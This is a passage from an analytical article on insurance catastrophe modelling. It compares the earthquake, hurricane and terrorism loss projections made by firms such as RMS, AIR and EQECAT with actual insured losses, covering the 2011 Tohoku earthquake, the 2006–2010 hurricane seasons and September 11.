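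The modelling firms allowed somewhat larger earthquakes. RMS's maximum for this stretch of the trench was 8.3, according to *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response* (Tabucchi and Grossi, 2012). An earthquake of that size releases about one-eleventh the energy of a magnitude 9.0. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the lessons learned* (2013) gives 8.75 for the third large firm, EQECAT, and 8.4 as the official maximum for the trench. But Insurance Journal (2011) reported that in the days after it struck, EQECAT described the earthquake as at least eight times stronger than any the firm had modelled in that area. If "stronger" refers to energy, that implies a maximum of about 8.4. Under any of these limits, the modelled probability of a magnitude 9.0 earthquake was zero.

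### Evidence for a larger earthquake

EQECAT's product manager, Maiclaire Bolton, overstated the case in 2013 by saying that no scientist had believed such an earthquake would happen. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, list papers from 1997 to 2010 that put the maximum magnitude in the world's subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, between 8.5 and 9.6. One of their methods compares the movement of the plates with the movement that earthquakes release. If the known earthquakes account for only part of the plates' movement, larger ones must eventually release the rest. They also show that the largest past earthquake usually understates the largest future one, and that the gap shrinks as the record grows. They estimate that a magnitude 9 earthquake occurs off Tohoku about every 350 years, but they published that figure after the event, so the earlier papers are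 better evidence that the risk was knowable. Even so, a modeller who used the bottom of the earlier papers' range would have excluded a magnitude 9.

Geologists had also found sand from an earlier tsunami 4 km or more inland on the Sendai Plain. A court chronicle records that tsunami and the great earthquake that caused it in the year 869. In *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami*, Okamura (2012) describes how his group simulated tsunamis from faults of different sizes and compared the simulated flooding with the extent of the sand. They concluded that the earthquake had a magnitude of at least 8.4 and that such tsunamis recurred about every 500 years. The official assessors received these results in the spring of 2010 and had almost finished evaluating them when the 2011 earthquake struck.

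If the assessors had finished a year earlier, the maps would probably still have understated the earthquake. The 2011 tsunami flooded land 1 to 2 km beyond the edge of the sand it left, so an estimate based on sand alone underestimates the size of an ancient tsunami. A magnitude 8.4 earthquake releases about one-eighth of the energy of a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, but including one on the maps would still have warned insurers of a large tsunami at Sendai.

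### The tsunami and the insured loss

AIR said within days that its Japanese earthquake model did not account for tsunamis, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Models Did Not Account for Japan Earthquake Tsunami Combo* (2011). Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief research officer, explained in PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that people had not thought the risk was large and that the last comparable tsunami in Japan was 1,100 years earlier. This explanation is weaker than it seems. The official assessment listed a magnitude 8.2 "tsunami earthquake" near the trench with a probability of about 20% within 30 years, a return period of about 135 years, which is well within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers use to set their capital. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 had also killed more than 225,000 people.

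Omitting the tsunami mattered less for insurers than for the people on the coast. Cotality's *10 Years Later the Great Tohoku Earthquake* estimates that the tsunami caused 15% of the insured property loss, while the shaking affected a much larger area. AIR first put the insured loss at $15–35 billion, then at $20–30 billion after it had mapped the flooded land from satellite images and added the tsunami. In April 2011, when insurers were still far from finishing their claims, Guin said AIR's model had done "extremely well", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Modelers Reassess Quake Tsunami Risks After Japan Event* (2011). Later figures are higher. AIR gave $30.7 billion in 2013, Swiss Re's *From peril to system* gives about $35 billion out of an economic loss of $210 billion, and Allianz's *Recovering from the shock* gives $40 billion.

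RMS's estimate of April 11, 2011 was $21–34 billion, close to these totals. Tabucchi and Grossi, who worked at RMS, compared it with the claims reported a year later, in dollars at the March 2011 exchange rate.

| Type of insurance | RMS estimate, April 2011 | Reported by April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, excluding the government's share | 4.0–5.5 | 8.0 |
| Co-operative insurers | 6.5–8.5 | 10.7 |
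| Commercial and industrial | 5.5–9.0 | Little public data |
| Railways, marine, aviation and cars | 2.0–3.0 | Little public data |
| Life insurance | 3.0–8.0 | 2.4 |

All three reported losses fell outside RMS's ranges. Measured from the midpoints of those ranges, claims from homes and co-operative insurers were $6.5 billion higher than RMS expected, and life insurance claims were $3.1 billion lower, so the errors partly cancelled. Tabucchi and Grossi call the estimate a relative success, which is fair for the total but generous for its parts. They conclude that RMS needed to review its data on insured property. AIR instead found from its own claims data that wooden houses were more vulnerable than it had thought. Most Japanese homes are wooden, so both explanations may be right.

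The insured loss also depends on whether the total includes the Japanese government's share or counts only private insurers. The government reinsures household earthquake cover, and it bore ¥555 billion ($6.7 billion) of the ¥1,224 billion paid to households by April 2012.

### Revisions that are hard to test

In November 2011, the official assessors added an earthquake of magnitude 8.4 to 9.0 off Tohoku, recurring every 600 years on average. Fujiwara and colleagues calculated that including it would have given a probability of about 15% for the 30 years from January 2011. In the updated official model described by J-SHIS, the government's hazard information service, the current probability is nearly zero, because the assessors assume that the fault needs centuries to build up strain again.

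The higher limits for other zones matter more. In the zone off the Boso peninsula, east of Tokyo, where the assessors had written "Unknown", the revised limit is magnitude 8.0 instead of 7.0. EQECAT began revising its maximum magnitude to 9 or more for subduction zones worldwide. AIR's 2013 model included tsunamis and liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet soil behave like a liquid, so buildings sink or tilt.

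AIR also began to publish what it calls Extreme Disaster Scenarios, events that are plausible but may be missing from its event sets. AIR Worldwide's *Unexpected Impacts Across Multiple Lines of Business* (2016) describes one in which four segments of the Nankai Trough, south of Japan, rupture and cost insurers ¥25 trillion, roughly nine times the Tohoku loss. AIR deliberately gives these scenarios no probability, so they do not change an insurer's modelled 1-in-200-year loss.

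Japan's record is still too short to confirm the revisions. If a magnitude 9 earthquake has a 1 in 600 chance of occurring there each year, the chance of none in fifteen years is 98%. Pooling data from the world's subduction zones gives a better test. Kagan and Jackson found no statistically significant difference between the zones' upper magnitudes, and they calculated a worldwide rate of about five magnitude 9 earthquakes a century, which matches the five that occurred. This supports higher limits everywhere, although they made the comparison after the fifth earthquake and a count of five is consistent with a wide range of rates.

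Clark told Insurance Journal in 2022 that some reinsurers had begun to multiply modelled losses by crude adjustment factors. Sugier uses models to compare contracts and advises reinsurers not to rely too much on the models for absolute values.

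## Five-year hurricane loss projections for 2006–2010

After Katrina, modelling firms adopted higher hurricane frequencies for a fixed period, which makes their projections the clearest test of any catastrophe model. Until 2005, AIR, EQECAT and RMS had based their frequencies on about a century of records. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 then cost insurers more than $80 billion, and many in the industry wanted an estimate for the next few years instead of a long-term average. In 2006 all three firms issued "near-term" models, which raised the expected insured loss from US hurricanes by 35% to 40% for 2006–2010.

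### How the firms reached their figures

In October 2005, about six weeks after Katrina, RMS gathered four hurricane scientists in Bermuda and asked them how many hurricanes would form, and how many would reach land, from 2006 to 2010. The newspaper article *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports that the four gave different estimates, all above the historical average, and that RMS took the mean. The expected number of major hurricanes (Category 3 or stronger) striking the United States rose from 0.63 a year to 0.90. One of the four, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, told St. John, "We were just winging it." His research suggested that storms would shift north from Florida towards the Carolinas, but he said RMS's facilitator had no time to discuss it.

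The RMS paper *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) describes a blend of statistics and expert judgement that put US landfalls 20% to 35% above the long-term average, depending on storm strength. St. John's figures imply 43% for major hurricanes. Modelled losses rose by 40% nationwide, according to Clark's review of the near-term models for the Society of Actuaries (2009), because the model added proportionally more major hurricanes than weak ones.

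The landfall record gave only modest support for the higher rate. *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers* (2005), a paper by RMS researchers, gives an average of 1.64 landfalls a year for 1900–1994 and 2.18 for 1995–2005. The later 11 years had 24 landfalls, compared with the 18 expected at the earlier rate. Even at that earlier rate, there would be about a 10% chance of 24 or more landfalls in 11 years, and the researchers already knew the record when they chose 1995 as the dividing year. In their comparison, a forecast based on the last 11 years "only just" beat one based on the last 106. The number of hurricanes in the whole Atlantic had risen more clearly, but insurers lose large sums only when hurricanes reach land.

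AIR forecast Atlantic surface temperatures five years ahead and calculated losses from the past relationship between warm water and hurricane risk in each coastal region. The projected losses were 40% higher nationwide. In 2007 AIR dropped the temperature forecast and instead calculated the losses to expect in a typical warm-ocean year, using only the warm years since 1900. The increase fell to 16%, a figure that applied only if the ocean was warm. According to St. John, AIR also told clients that it considered only its long-term model credible. EQECAT attributed its increase to climate conditions that favour tropical storms, and that increase stayed at 35% to 37% throughout.

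RMS kept its 40% increase after consulting more experts in 2006 and 2007, then changed its method. In October 2008 it gave seven scientists 30 counters each to distribute among 39 statistical models, according to their trust in each. The weighted result was 0.80 major landfalls a year, which removed more than a third of the original increase. In 2009 RMS lowered its projected losses to about 25% above the long-term average. Roger Pielke, an environmental scientist who took part, later assigned the weights with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. Pielke (2010), in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune*, concludes that the results depended on RMS's method and little on the choice of experts. If so, the consistency between panels, which RMS cited in its defence, was not evidence that the rate was right.

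### Projected and actual losses

The consultancy Karen Clark & Company compared the projections with insured losses in three reports between December 2008 and January 2011. None of the firms had published a five-year total, so Clark calculated one for each. She assumed a long-term average of $10 billion a year, based on public information about the AIR and RMS models, and raised it by each firm's percentage. The actual losses come from Property Claim Services. The table is in billions of dollars. Its figures for 2009 and 2010 are the differences between the running totals in her successive reports, as reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2010) and Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*.

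| Year | Actual insured loss | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0 | 10 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| 2007 | 0 | 10 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| 2008 | 13.3 | 10 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| 2009 | 0 | 10 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| 2010 | 1.9 | 10 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| Total | 15.2 | 50 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 |

The projections were four to four and a half times the actual loss. Most of that gap would have existed without the near-term adjustments. RMS's total was $52 billion too high, and the long-term average would still have been $34.8 billion too high over the same years, so the adjustment accounts for about a third of RMS's error.

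Clark had an interest in the outcome. She was still chief executive of AIR, the firm she had founded, in April 2006, according to Verisk's *Catastrophe Losses Will Double About Every 10 Years* (2006). By the time of the first report, she ran a rival firm that advised insurers on catastrophe risk. AIR's original projection, which she criticised in her reports along with the others, dates from her time there. Her arithmetic is easy to check, and its main assumption is the $10 billion. EQECAT's David Smith repeated her estimate that the three models implied $12–13 billion a year and did not dispute it.

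### The modellers' reply

RMS told PropertyCasualty360 that Clark had misunderstood what the models were for. They give the average number of landfalls to expect "over many five-year periods", so one period's total cannot show they are wrong. Smith objected to the dates, because hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, more than any of the models projected.

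Smith's figures show how much depends on one or two seasons, but 2004 and 2005 are not evidence for the models. The firms raised their frequency estimates because of those seasons, so including them would test the projections against the data that prompted them.

RMS's point about averages is correct, and Clark's own statements support it. According to Insurance Journal, she calculated in her first report that another Katrina could still bring losses to 40% above average by the end of 2010. She later described the 2000s as an average decade for hurricane losses. At $10 billion a year, an average decade costs insurers $100 billion. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost more than $80 billion, so the other eight years together cost perhaps $20 billion. A five-year total of $15.2 billion is therefore normal for a period without a burst of very costly storms.

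A rough calculation shows that the total is only weak evidence about which view was right. If such a burst has a 10% chance of beginning in any year under the long-term average, and a 14% chance if the risk is 40% higher, the chance of five years without one is 59% in the first case and 47% in the second. The quiet period therefore favours the long-term average by a factor of only about 1.25. An analyst who considered the two views equally likely in 2006 should have put a probability of about 56% on the long-term average by 2011.

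The number of landfalls is better evidence than the dollar total, because one storm cannot dominate it. Four hurricanes struck the United States in the five years. According to St. John, RMS's model implied at least 11, and the long-term rate of 1.7 a year implies 8.5. If landfalls are independent, the chance of four or fewer is 7% at the long-term rate and 1.5% at RMS's. Exactly four landfalls are 4.3 times as likely at the long-term rate as at RMS's, which would raise the same analyst's probability for the long-term rate from 50% to 81%. Four landfalls are only about 2.2 times as likely at the long-term rate as under AIR's revised projection, if the whole 16% increase came from extra landfalls. This evidence would be weaker if landfalls tend to cluster in active years.

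The test is therefore moderate evidence against RMS's original rate, where the error was probably in hurricane frequency, but very weak evidence against AIR's revised rate. It does not confirm the long-term average either, since four landfalls would be unusually few under that average too. The dollar total was low partly because the hurricanes that struck cost insurers an average of $3.8 billion each, compared with about $5.9 billion under Clark's assumptions.

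RMS's defence fits less well with how it had presented the model. In March 2006, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006), RMS took a "clear, unambiguous position" that clients should manage their risks as if hurricane activity would remain high. It recommended the near-term model for all standard uses by insurers, reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators. The rating agency A.M. Best had already adopted the model in December 2005 to test whether insurers could survive two severe hurricanes in a row. St. John reports that the new rates left the industry $82 billion short of the capital that test required. RMS's standard would require many five-year periods with the climate of 2006–2010, which will never exist, so no experience could have shown the projection to be wrong while insurers were using it to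 set prices.

In Florida, a state commission must approve a model before insurers may use it to set home insurance rates. RMS withdrew its near-term model from review when it learned that the reviewers planned to reject it. Their draft report questioned how RMS had chosen its four scientists and why it had invited so few. Reinsurers in Bermuda, whom Florida does not regulate, used the model anyway, and Florida's insurers passed the higher cost of reinsurance on to homeowners.

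### Near-term models after 2010

RMS replaced the expert panel with a formula. By 2018, its five-year rates were a weighted average of 13 statistical models, with more weight for those that best reproduced past hurricane activity (RMS, 2018). This removed the arbitrary choice of experts, though someone still has to choose the models. Moody's, which now owns RMS, says in *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* that RMS is the only vendor with a rolling five-year forecast, and that it also offers a long-term rate calculated from landfalls since 1900.

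AIR continued to offer its warm-ocean model as an alternative to its long-term model. In InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*, RMS argues that a selection of past warm years cannot represent conditions that have never occurred. That is true, but past warm years can at least be checked against recorded losses. Pielke (2011), in *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, asks users to justify every departure from the historical record so that others can tell evidence from judgement.

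Verisk, AIR's parent, has since raised its estimate of US hurricane risk for different reasons. In its 2026 report, Verisk says that Atlantic temperatures are extremely unlikely to return to the low levels of the 1960s to 1980s, when aerosol pollution cooled the ocean, and it now models more hurricane activity than the historical record shows. The scientific case for a higher estimate is stronger than it was in 2006, but the projection has no end date, which makes it harder to test.

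### Verisk's global average and recent losses

Verisk's modelled average annual insured loss from all natural catastrophes worldwide was $152 billion in its *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025) and is now $171 billion. Actual insured losses averaged $139 billion a year over 2021–2025 and $134 billion over 2016–2025, in 2025 dollars and adjusted for growth in insured property. Insured losses in the first half of 2026 were $47 billion.

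A fair test has to use the earlier editions, so the table increases each published average by 7% a year, the growth rate of insured property, to bring it to 2025.

| Edition | Published average ($ billion) | At 2025 property values ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 87 | 114 |
| 2022 | 100 | 123 |
| 2023 | 109 | 125 |
| 2024 | 120 | 128 |
| 2025 | 152 | 152 |
| Mean | 114 | 128 |

The editions on sale in each year projected average losses of $128 billion a year, or $137 billion if each one reflects the property values of the year before. Actual losses averaged $139 billion a year, close to both figures. These projections were more accurate than those of the hurricane models, but they were also easier to get right. Almost two-thirds of Verisk's 2025 average comes from thunderstorms, floods, winter storms and wildfires, which cause large losses every year, so a five-year total depends less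 on whether one great storm strikes. The older editions also covered fewer countries and perils, and some of the actual losses came from those they did not cover.

Verisk raised its average by 27% between the 2024 and 2025 editions, after five years in which losses had exceeded the older figures. The 2026 average is 15% to 23% above the actual losses of 2021–2025, depending on the same assumption about property values. Verisk calls the recent below-average losses a "favorable draw", and its curve supports that explanation. The model gives a 5% chance of losses of at least $309 billion in any year, so 77% of five-year periods would contain no such year. None occurred from 2016 to 2025. Replacing one average year of the last five with a $309 billion year would raise the five-year mean from $139 billion to $173 billion. Recent losses are therefore equally consistent with a true average of $171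 billion or $140 billion.

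## Insured losses of September 11, 2001, and how terrorism was priced before

Insurers covered terrorism in the United States long before anyone sold a model of it. RMS describes the risk before 2001 as "largely unmodeled and inadequately priced". No exceedance probability curve therefore exists to compare with the losses of September 11, but insurers' expectations can be seen in the premiums they charged for terrorism and in the damage that underwriters thought a single building could suffer.

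### Cover without a separate charge

Before September 11, American commercial policies normally covered terrorism without mentioning it, although insurers excluded nuclear attacks. *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, calls this cover "a normal feature of insurance contracts". Hillman's 2002 testimony for GAO, also titled *Terrorism Insurance*, explains that insurers thought the risk too low to identify or price separately. Seaquist's AIR article *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11* (2011) describes the cover as "essentially free of charge" and adds that insurers had not needed to track how much terrorism exposure they had in one place.

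Warren Buffett expected his company Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the reinsurer General Re, to lose $2.275 billion from the attacks. Insurance Journal's *Warren Buffett Explains $679M Loss, Gives Shareholders Update* (2001) quotes him saying that Berkshire and the rest of the industry had received no additional premium for terrorism, which he called "a huge mistake". In his next annual letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Earnings Hit by Sept. 11th* (2002), he wrote that he had broken the Noah rule ("Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does") by seeing the danger and not acting on it.

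### The bombings of the 1990s

Insurers had paid claims for six large bombings in the nine years before the attacks. The insured losses below come from Mitchell and Silke and are in 2005 dollars. They cover property damage and business interruption, which is income that firms lose while they cannot trade.

| Date | Attack | Insured loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | IRA bomb in the City of London | 740 |
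| February 1993 | Truck bomb under the World Trade Center | 800 |
| April 1993 | IRA bomb near the NatWest Tower, London | 1,000 |
| April 1995 | Truck bomb in Oklahoma City | 160 |
| February 1996 | IRA bomb in London's Docklands | 286 |
| June 1996 | IRA bomb in Manchester | 820 |
| September 2001 | World Trade Center and Pentagon | 20,953 |

The six bombings together cost insurers $3.8 billion, less than a fifth of the last figure in the table. At the prices of the time, insurers paid $510 million for the 1993 World Trade Center bomb and $125 million for Oklahoma City, according to a chapter by the economist Robert Hartwig in *Insurance and September 11* (Liedtke and Courbage, 2002). (Inflation alone would raise the $510 million to about $690 million by 2005, not $800 million, so the two sources probably count slightly different claims.)

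Within months of the 1992 attack in Britain, the large European reinsurers announced that they would exclude terrorism from January 1993, and the British government had to step in as reinsurer. American insurers continued to cover terrorism without charge. Hans-Jürgen Schinzler, then chairman of the reinsurer Munich Re, explains in Liedtke and Courbage's volume that insurers judged a country's exposure mainly by its political stability and past attacks. They excluded terrorism or relied on state schemes in Israel, South Africa, Spain and, after 1992, Britain. In countries they considered stable, they assumed that an attack would cost about as much as an ordinary fire or explosion.

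The 1993 World Trade Center bombing also reassured insurers. According to Schinzler, it had seemed to show that conventional terrorism could not seriously hurt "giants made of tons of steel and concrete". But one truck bomb in a garage was evidence only about truck bombs of that size. Competition also discouraged insurers from charging for terrorism. In the 1990s they were widening their cover to keep large clients, and any that added a terrorism premium would have risked losing business to one that did not.

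Pricing from past losses would not have helped much. The two American bombings cost $635 million over the eight years from 1993 to 2000, or about $80 million a year. At that rate, American insurers would have needed about 500 years of premiums to pay for September 11. The British losses would have raised the estimated frequency of attacks, but the largest of them was only $1 billion. The largest event on record was a poor guide to the largest possible one, as it was for the earthquakes off Tohoku.

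### The loss by type of insurance

In the summer of 2002, the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body where Hartwig was chief economist, estimated the insured loss at $40.2 billion. The breakdown comes from EHS Today's *9/11 and Insurance* and Hartwig's chapter.

| Type of insurance | Estimated insured loss, 2002 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Business interruption | 11.0 |
| Liability other than aviation | 10.0 |
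| Property other than the twin towers | 6.0 |
| The twin towers | 3.5 |
| Aviation liability | 3.5 |
| Life | 2.7 |
| Workers' compensation | 2.0 |
| Cancelled events | 1.0 |
| Aircraft | 0.5 |

Damage to buildings and their contents made up less than a quarter of the total insured loss, whereas most of the losses from Hurricane Andrew were in property insurance. Life insurance and workers' compensation, which pays for deaths and injuries at work, had never had a catastrophe before. The economic loss was larger than the insured loss, and Hartwig cites an estimate of $83 billion for New York City alone, including $39 billion of lost output.

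### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for insured losses from the attacks range from about $17 billion to $50 billion or more, mainly because they include different types of insurance and use the prices of different years. Property Claim Services first estimated $16.6 billion, in a release published by Verisk, and raised this to $20.3 billion in June 2002, according to Insurance Journal (2002). Both figures cover only property damage and related claims such as business interruption. The same types of insurance add up to $20.5 billion in the institute's breakdown, which is close to the revised estimate. Mitchell and Silke put these claims at $20.95 billion and claims for all types of insurance at $35.6 billion.

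Mitchell and Silke's $35.6 billion is lower than the Insurance Information Institute's first total, even though it is in later dollars, because the institute later lowered its estimate to about $32.5 billion, or $40.02 billion in 2010 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 10% from 2001 to 2005, which turns $32.5 billion into roughly $35.8 billion, almost the same as Mitchell and Silke's figure. Claims Journal (2009) gives the same loss as $39.5 billion in 2008 dollars. The 2002 estimate of $40.2 billion is close to the 2010-dollar figure only by coincidence, since it is a higher estimate in older dollars. RMS's figure of $47 billion, published in 2021, has no price year, but it is probably the same loss too, since inflation would raise $32.5 billion to about $47 billion by 2019 and $50 billion by 2021.

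Early estimates after September 11 were too high, unlike those after Katrina. In late 2001 they ranged from $25 billion to $70 billion, and a December survey of 19 organisations had a midpoint of $43 billion, about a third above the later total. Early reports put deaths at the World Trade Center at 6,500, more than twice the final number, and Hartwig attributes the first reductions in the estimates to the falling death toll. Liability was the most uncertain item, with estimates from $5 billion to $20 billion. Congress capped the airlines' liability within two weeks and set up a fund that paid victims and their families $7 billion, according to *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, Lynch's retrospective for the Casualty Actuarial Society. The cap and the fund probably explain much of the later reduction.

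### Many policies on one site

The World Trade Center stood on 16 acres and housed about 1,200 firms. Schinzler reports that debris and fire damaged around 100 buildings nearby. The owner, the leaseholder and the tenants had separate policies, often with different insurers, and the tenants' employees had life insurance and workers' compensation. Insurers had added up their exposure across types of insurance only for natural disasters. An insurer could in principle have listed all its policies at one address, but many reinsurers could not, because they had agreed to take a share of everything an insurer wrote without seeing the individual policies. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of the loss.

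Business interruption losses were especially hard to add up because the policies often paid firms whose own premises were intact. Some firms claimed because the authorities had closed their streets, and others because a supplier, a customer or a telephone company had stopped working. Schinzler thinks these generous covers did more than the physical damage to push insurers to the limits of their capacity. Aviation insurers routinely sold each airline $1.5 billion of liability cover, and because American and United each lost two aircraft, the limits for the four crashes came to $6 billion.

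Underwriters did have explicit loss estimates for the towers. They decide how much of a large building to insure based on its probable maximum loss, the worst damage they expect under unfavourable but not extreme circumstances. According to Schinzler, some assumed that the worst event at the World Trade Center would damage no more than ten floors, out of 110 in each tower. Munich Re used a figure almost three times as high, still less than a third of a tower.

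A low estimate of the largest possible loss encourages an insurer to take a larger share. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $50 million on a building worth $1 billion. If it assumes that no fire can destroy more than a tenth of the building, the largest possible loss is $100 million and it can insure half of the building. If a fire destroys the whole building, the insurer owes $500 million, ten times what it was willing to lose. The low estimate was clearly a size error, because underwriters had made it before the event and used it to set their shares. The unnoticed accumulation of policies was also a size error, because the insurers had incomplete data on what they covered.

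### One occurrence or two

Insurers also disagreed with the towers' leaseholder, Silverstein Properties, about what the policies meant. Silverstein had leased the towers in the summer of 2001, and its brokers had arranged $3.55 billion of cover from 22 insurers. The limit applied to each "occurrence", so the insurers owed at most $3.55 billion if the two crashes were one occurrence, or about $7 billion if they were two. In a statement in Insurance Journal, a representative of Swiss Re, one of the insurers, argued that the centre "was destroyed only once". Swiss Re also claimed that Silverstein had valued the property at $5 billion, including lost income, but had declined to pay for that much cover.

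The policies did not settle whether the attacks were one occurrence or two, because the insurers had agreed to provide cover but had not issued final wordings. Two draft forms were in circulation, and only one specifically defined an occurrence. According to Claims Journal (2004), a first jury decided that Swiss Re, Chubb, several Lloyd's insurers and others had relied on the form with the definition, so they owed one payment. In December 2004, a second jury decided that the attacks were two occurrences for nine other insurers. The law firm Proskauer puts those nine insurers' share of the cover at $1.1 billion, which the verdict doubled to $2.2 billion. An appeals court upheld both verdicts. Silverstein eventually received $4.55 billion, a billion more than the limit for one occurrence.

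A model would not have prevented this coverage error, because even a perfect simulation of the fires would have needed someone to decide whether to apply the limit once or twice. The $3.55 billion in dispute was about as large as the institute's whole estimate for the towers.

Nearly every property policy excluded acts of war, and President Bush had called the attacks an act of war. Insurers quickly concluded that the exclusion would probably fail in court, because the United States had not been in a formal state of war with any country that morning. If they had invoked it successfully, policyholders would have borne much of the $20 billion in property and business interruption losses.

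### An event on nobody's list

Liedtke and Courbage write in their introduction that the attack "figured in no insurance scenario", and insurers had no formal event set that could have included it. The introduction also uses the word "unthinkable", which is too strong. Hartwig mentions that insurers ran scenarios such as two jumbo jets colliding over a major city, and Lynch recalls that a B-25 bomber hit the Empire State Building in 1945 and killed 14 people. Terrorists had also already attacked the same complex, and insurers had paid for the damage, but nobody had combined a terrorist attack on the towers with an air disaster over a city.

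It is much harder to say whether insurers also misjudged the frequency of attacks, because they never stated a probability. If an attack costing $40 billion had a 1 in 100 chance each year, it would add $400 million to the average annual loss, five times what the American bombings had cost. At 1 in 500 it would add $80 million, about the same as the bombings, so free cover was underpriced at either probability.

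Insurers survived largely because they held capital against other disasters. Three Allianz executives write in Liedtke and Courbage's volume that the loss was no larger than the natural catastrophes insurers had tested for. Hartwig (2021), in *September 11, 2001*, puts the capital of American property and casualty insurers at $298.2 billion in mid-2001. Insurers had not tested for a simultaneous fall in share prices. World stock markets fell by more than 12% in two weeks, and Allianz's property and casualty companies lost over €4 billion on their investments in the first days, compared with €1.5 billion in claims. By July 2002 only one reinsurer had failed, a Japanese company with heavy aviation exposure.

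### The withdrawal of reinsurers

Aviation insurers reacted first, cancelling their war and terrorism cover effective September 25, 2001. They then offered it again at $1.25 per passenger, with a limit of $50 million for harm to people and property on the ground. Airlines needed far more cover to keep flying, so governments provided the rest.

Property reinsurers took longer because their contracts had to expire first. Most expired in January 2002, and Hillman reports that few new ones included terrorism. Regulators do not control the terms of reinsurance, but in most states they must approve changes to ordinary policies. By late February, 45 states had approved a standard exclusion for attacks that caused more than $25 million of damage or 50 serious casualties. The other five states accounted for more than 35% of the commercial insurance market. Workers' compensation insurers could not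 exclude terrorism in any state, and about 30 states required fire policies to cover fires of any cause. Insurers also had to wait for each policy to come up for renewal, so some carried terrorism risk for up to a year after their reinsurers had dropped it.

Within four months, much of the market went from covering terrorism at no charge to refusing to cover it at almost any price. Neither position was based on an estimate of how likely an attack was, and insurers told GAO in October 2001 that they did not know how much to charge. Caution was more reasonable than after a hurricane, because a successful attack is evidence about the attackers' abilities and may encourage others.

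Munich Re sold some terrorism cover without knowing how likely an attack was. It fixed a yearly budget for its total terrorism liabilities, excluded nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, and reserved the right to cancel at short notice. Schinzler compares this with insuring a new technology, for which underwriters start from provisional assumptions and correct them as claims arrive. He admits that the assumptions carry a considerable risk of error, especially about frequency. The budget limits the reinsurer's losses if the assumptions are wrong, but it does not show whether the premium is adequate. In November 2002 Congress created a federal backstop, which voided the new exclusions. By then AIR had released the first commercial terrorism model.

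## Terrorism loss projections after 2001 and the losses that followed

RMS also released a terrorism model in 2002. Insurance Journal reported that Insurance Services Office, which calculates expected claims for insurers, used AIR's model for its terrorism figures after the federal backstop took effect. Ulrich (2006), testifying to Congress for RMS in *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*, said that well over 100 insurers, reinsurers and brokers used the RMS model. Since 2002 no attack in North America or Western Europe has cost insurers nearly as much as September 11 did. The models may have overstated the risk, security services may have prevented attacks, or the period may be too short to tell.

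### How the models set attack frequency

RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a 2005 study that used the RMS model, defines terrorism risk as the probability of an attack, multiplied by the probability that the attack causes damage, multiplied by the expected damage if it does. If a target has a 10% chance of attack in a year, 30% of attacks cause damage, and a damaging attack costs $2 billion on average, the average annual loss is $60 million. The three main commercial models differ mostly in how they estimate the probabilities.

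Sunstone, which the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter now owns, starts from a public database of past attacks. Mitchell and Silke describe how it turns them into frequencies. An attack in the last five years counts as 0.65, one from five to ten years ago as 0.25, one from ten to 25 years ago as 0.08 and an older one as 0.02. Two small bombings of police stations, one in 2018 and one in 1990, score 0.67. Sunstone's analysts then convert the score into a share of all attacks in one of eight world regions, so if the region's scores add up to 67, small bombings of police stations get 1%. If the region had 200 attacks in the year before the model's release, that 1% becomes two attacks a year, which the analysts may raise or lower by up to 20%. Sunstone makes no numerical adjustment for foiled plots, and a single quiet year can lower its frequencies sharply.

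RMS estimates how many attacks terrorists will attempt in a year and subtracts those that the authorities will stop. It then divides the successful attacks among its scenarios according to the likelihood of each weapon, city and type of target. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which terrorists have seldom used, it builds an event tree, a chain of steps such as obtaining the material and constructing the device, each with its own probability. RMS assumes that larger plots are easier to detect. If each member had a 20% chance of exposing the plot (an invented figure), a lone attacker would escape detection 80% of the time, a group of ten 11% of the time, and a group of 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, about 1.4% of the time.

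AIR's model, which runs on its Touchstone software, relies most on experts. AIR asks former members of the FBI, the CIA and other agencies to break each kind of plot into steps and estimate each step's resources, skill, time and chance of success. It combines their answers with incident data using the Delphi method, a RAND procedure for turning expert opinion into probabilities. The experts have some idea how many attacks the authorities foil, so AIR can allow for foiled attacks.

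Small disagreements about the chance of success at each step of a plot can produce large differences in the modelled frequency of successful attacks. A plot with four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 6% of the time. If the chance at each step is 60%, the plot succeeds 13% of the time, and the modelled loss roughly doubles.

### Projections from 2002 to 2016

In public, the vendors usually said whether the risk was rising or falling, but rarely how high it was. Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model*, from September 2002, quotes Rohan Gunaratna, an adviser to RMS, as saying "one can safely predict" that al-Qaeda would continue to make spectacular attacks by land, sea and air. RMS's first model covered about 1,500 targets and 16 kinds of attack.

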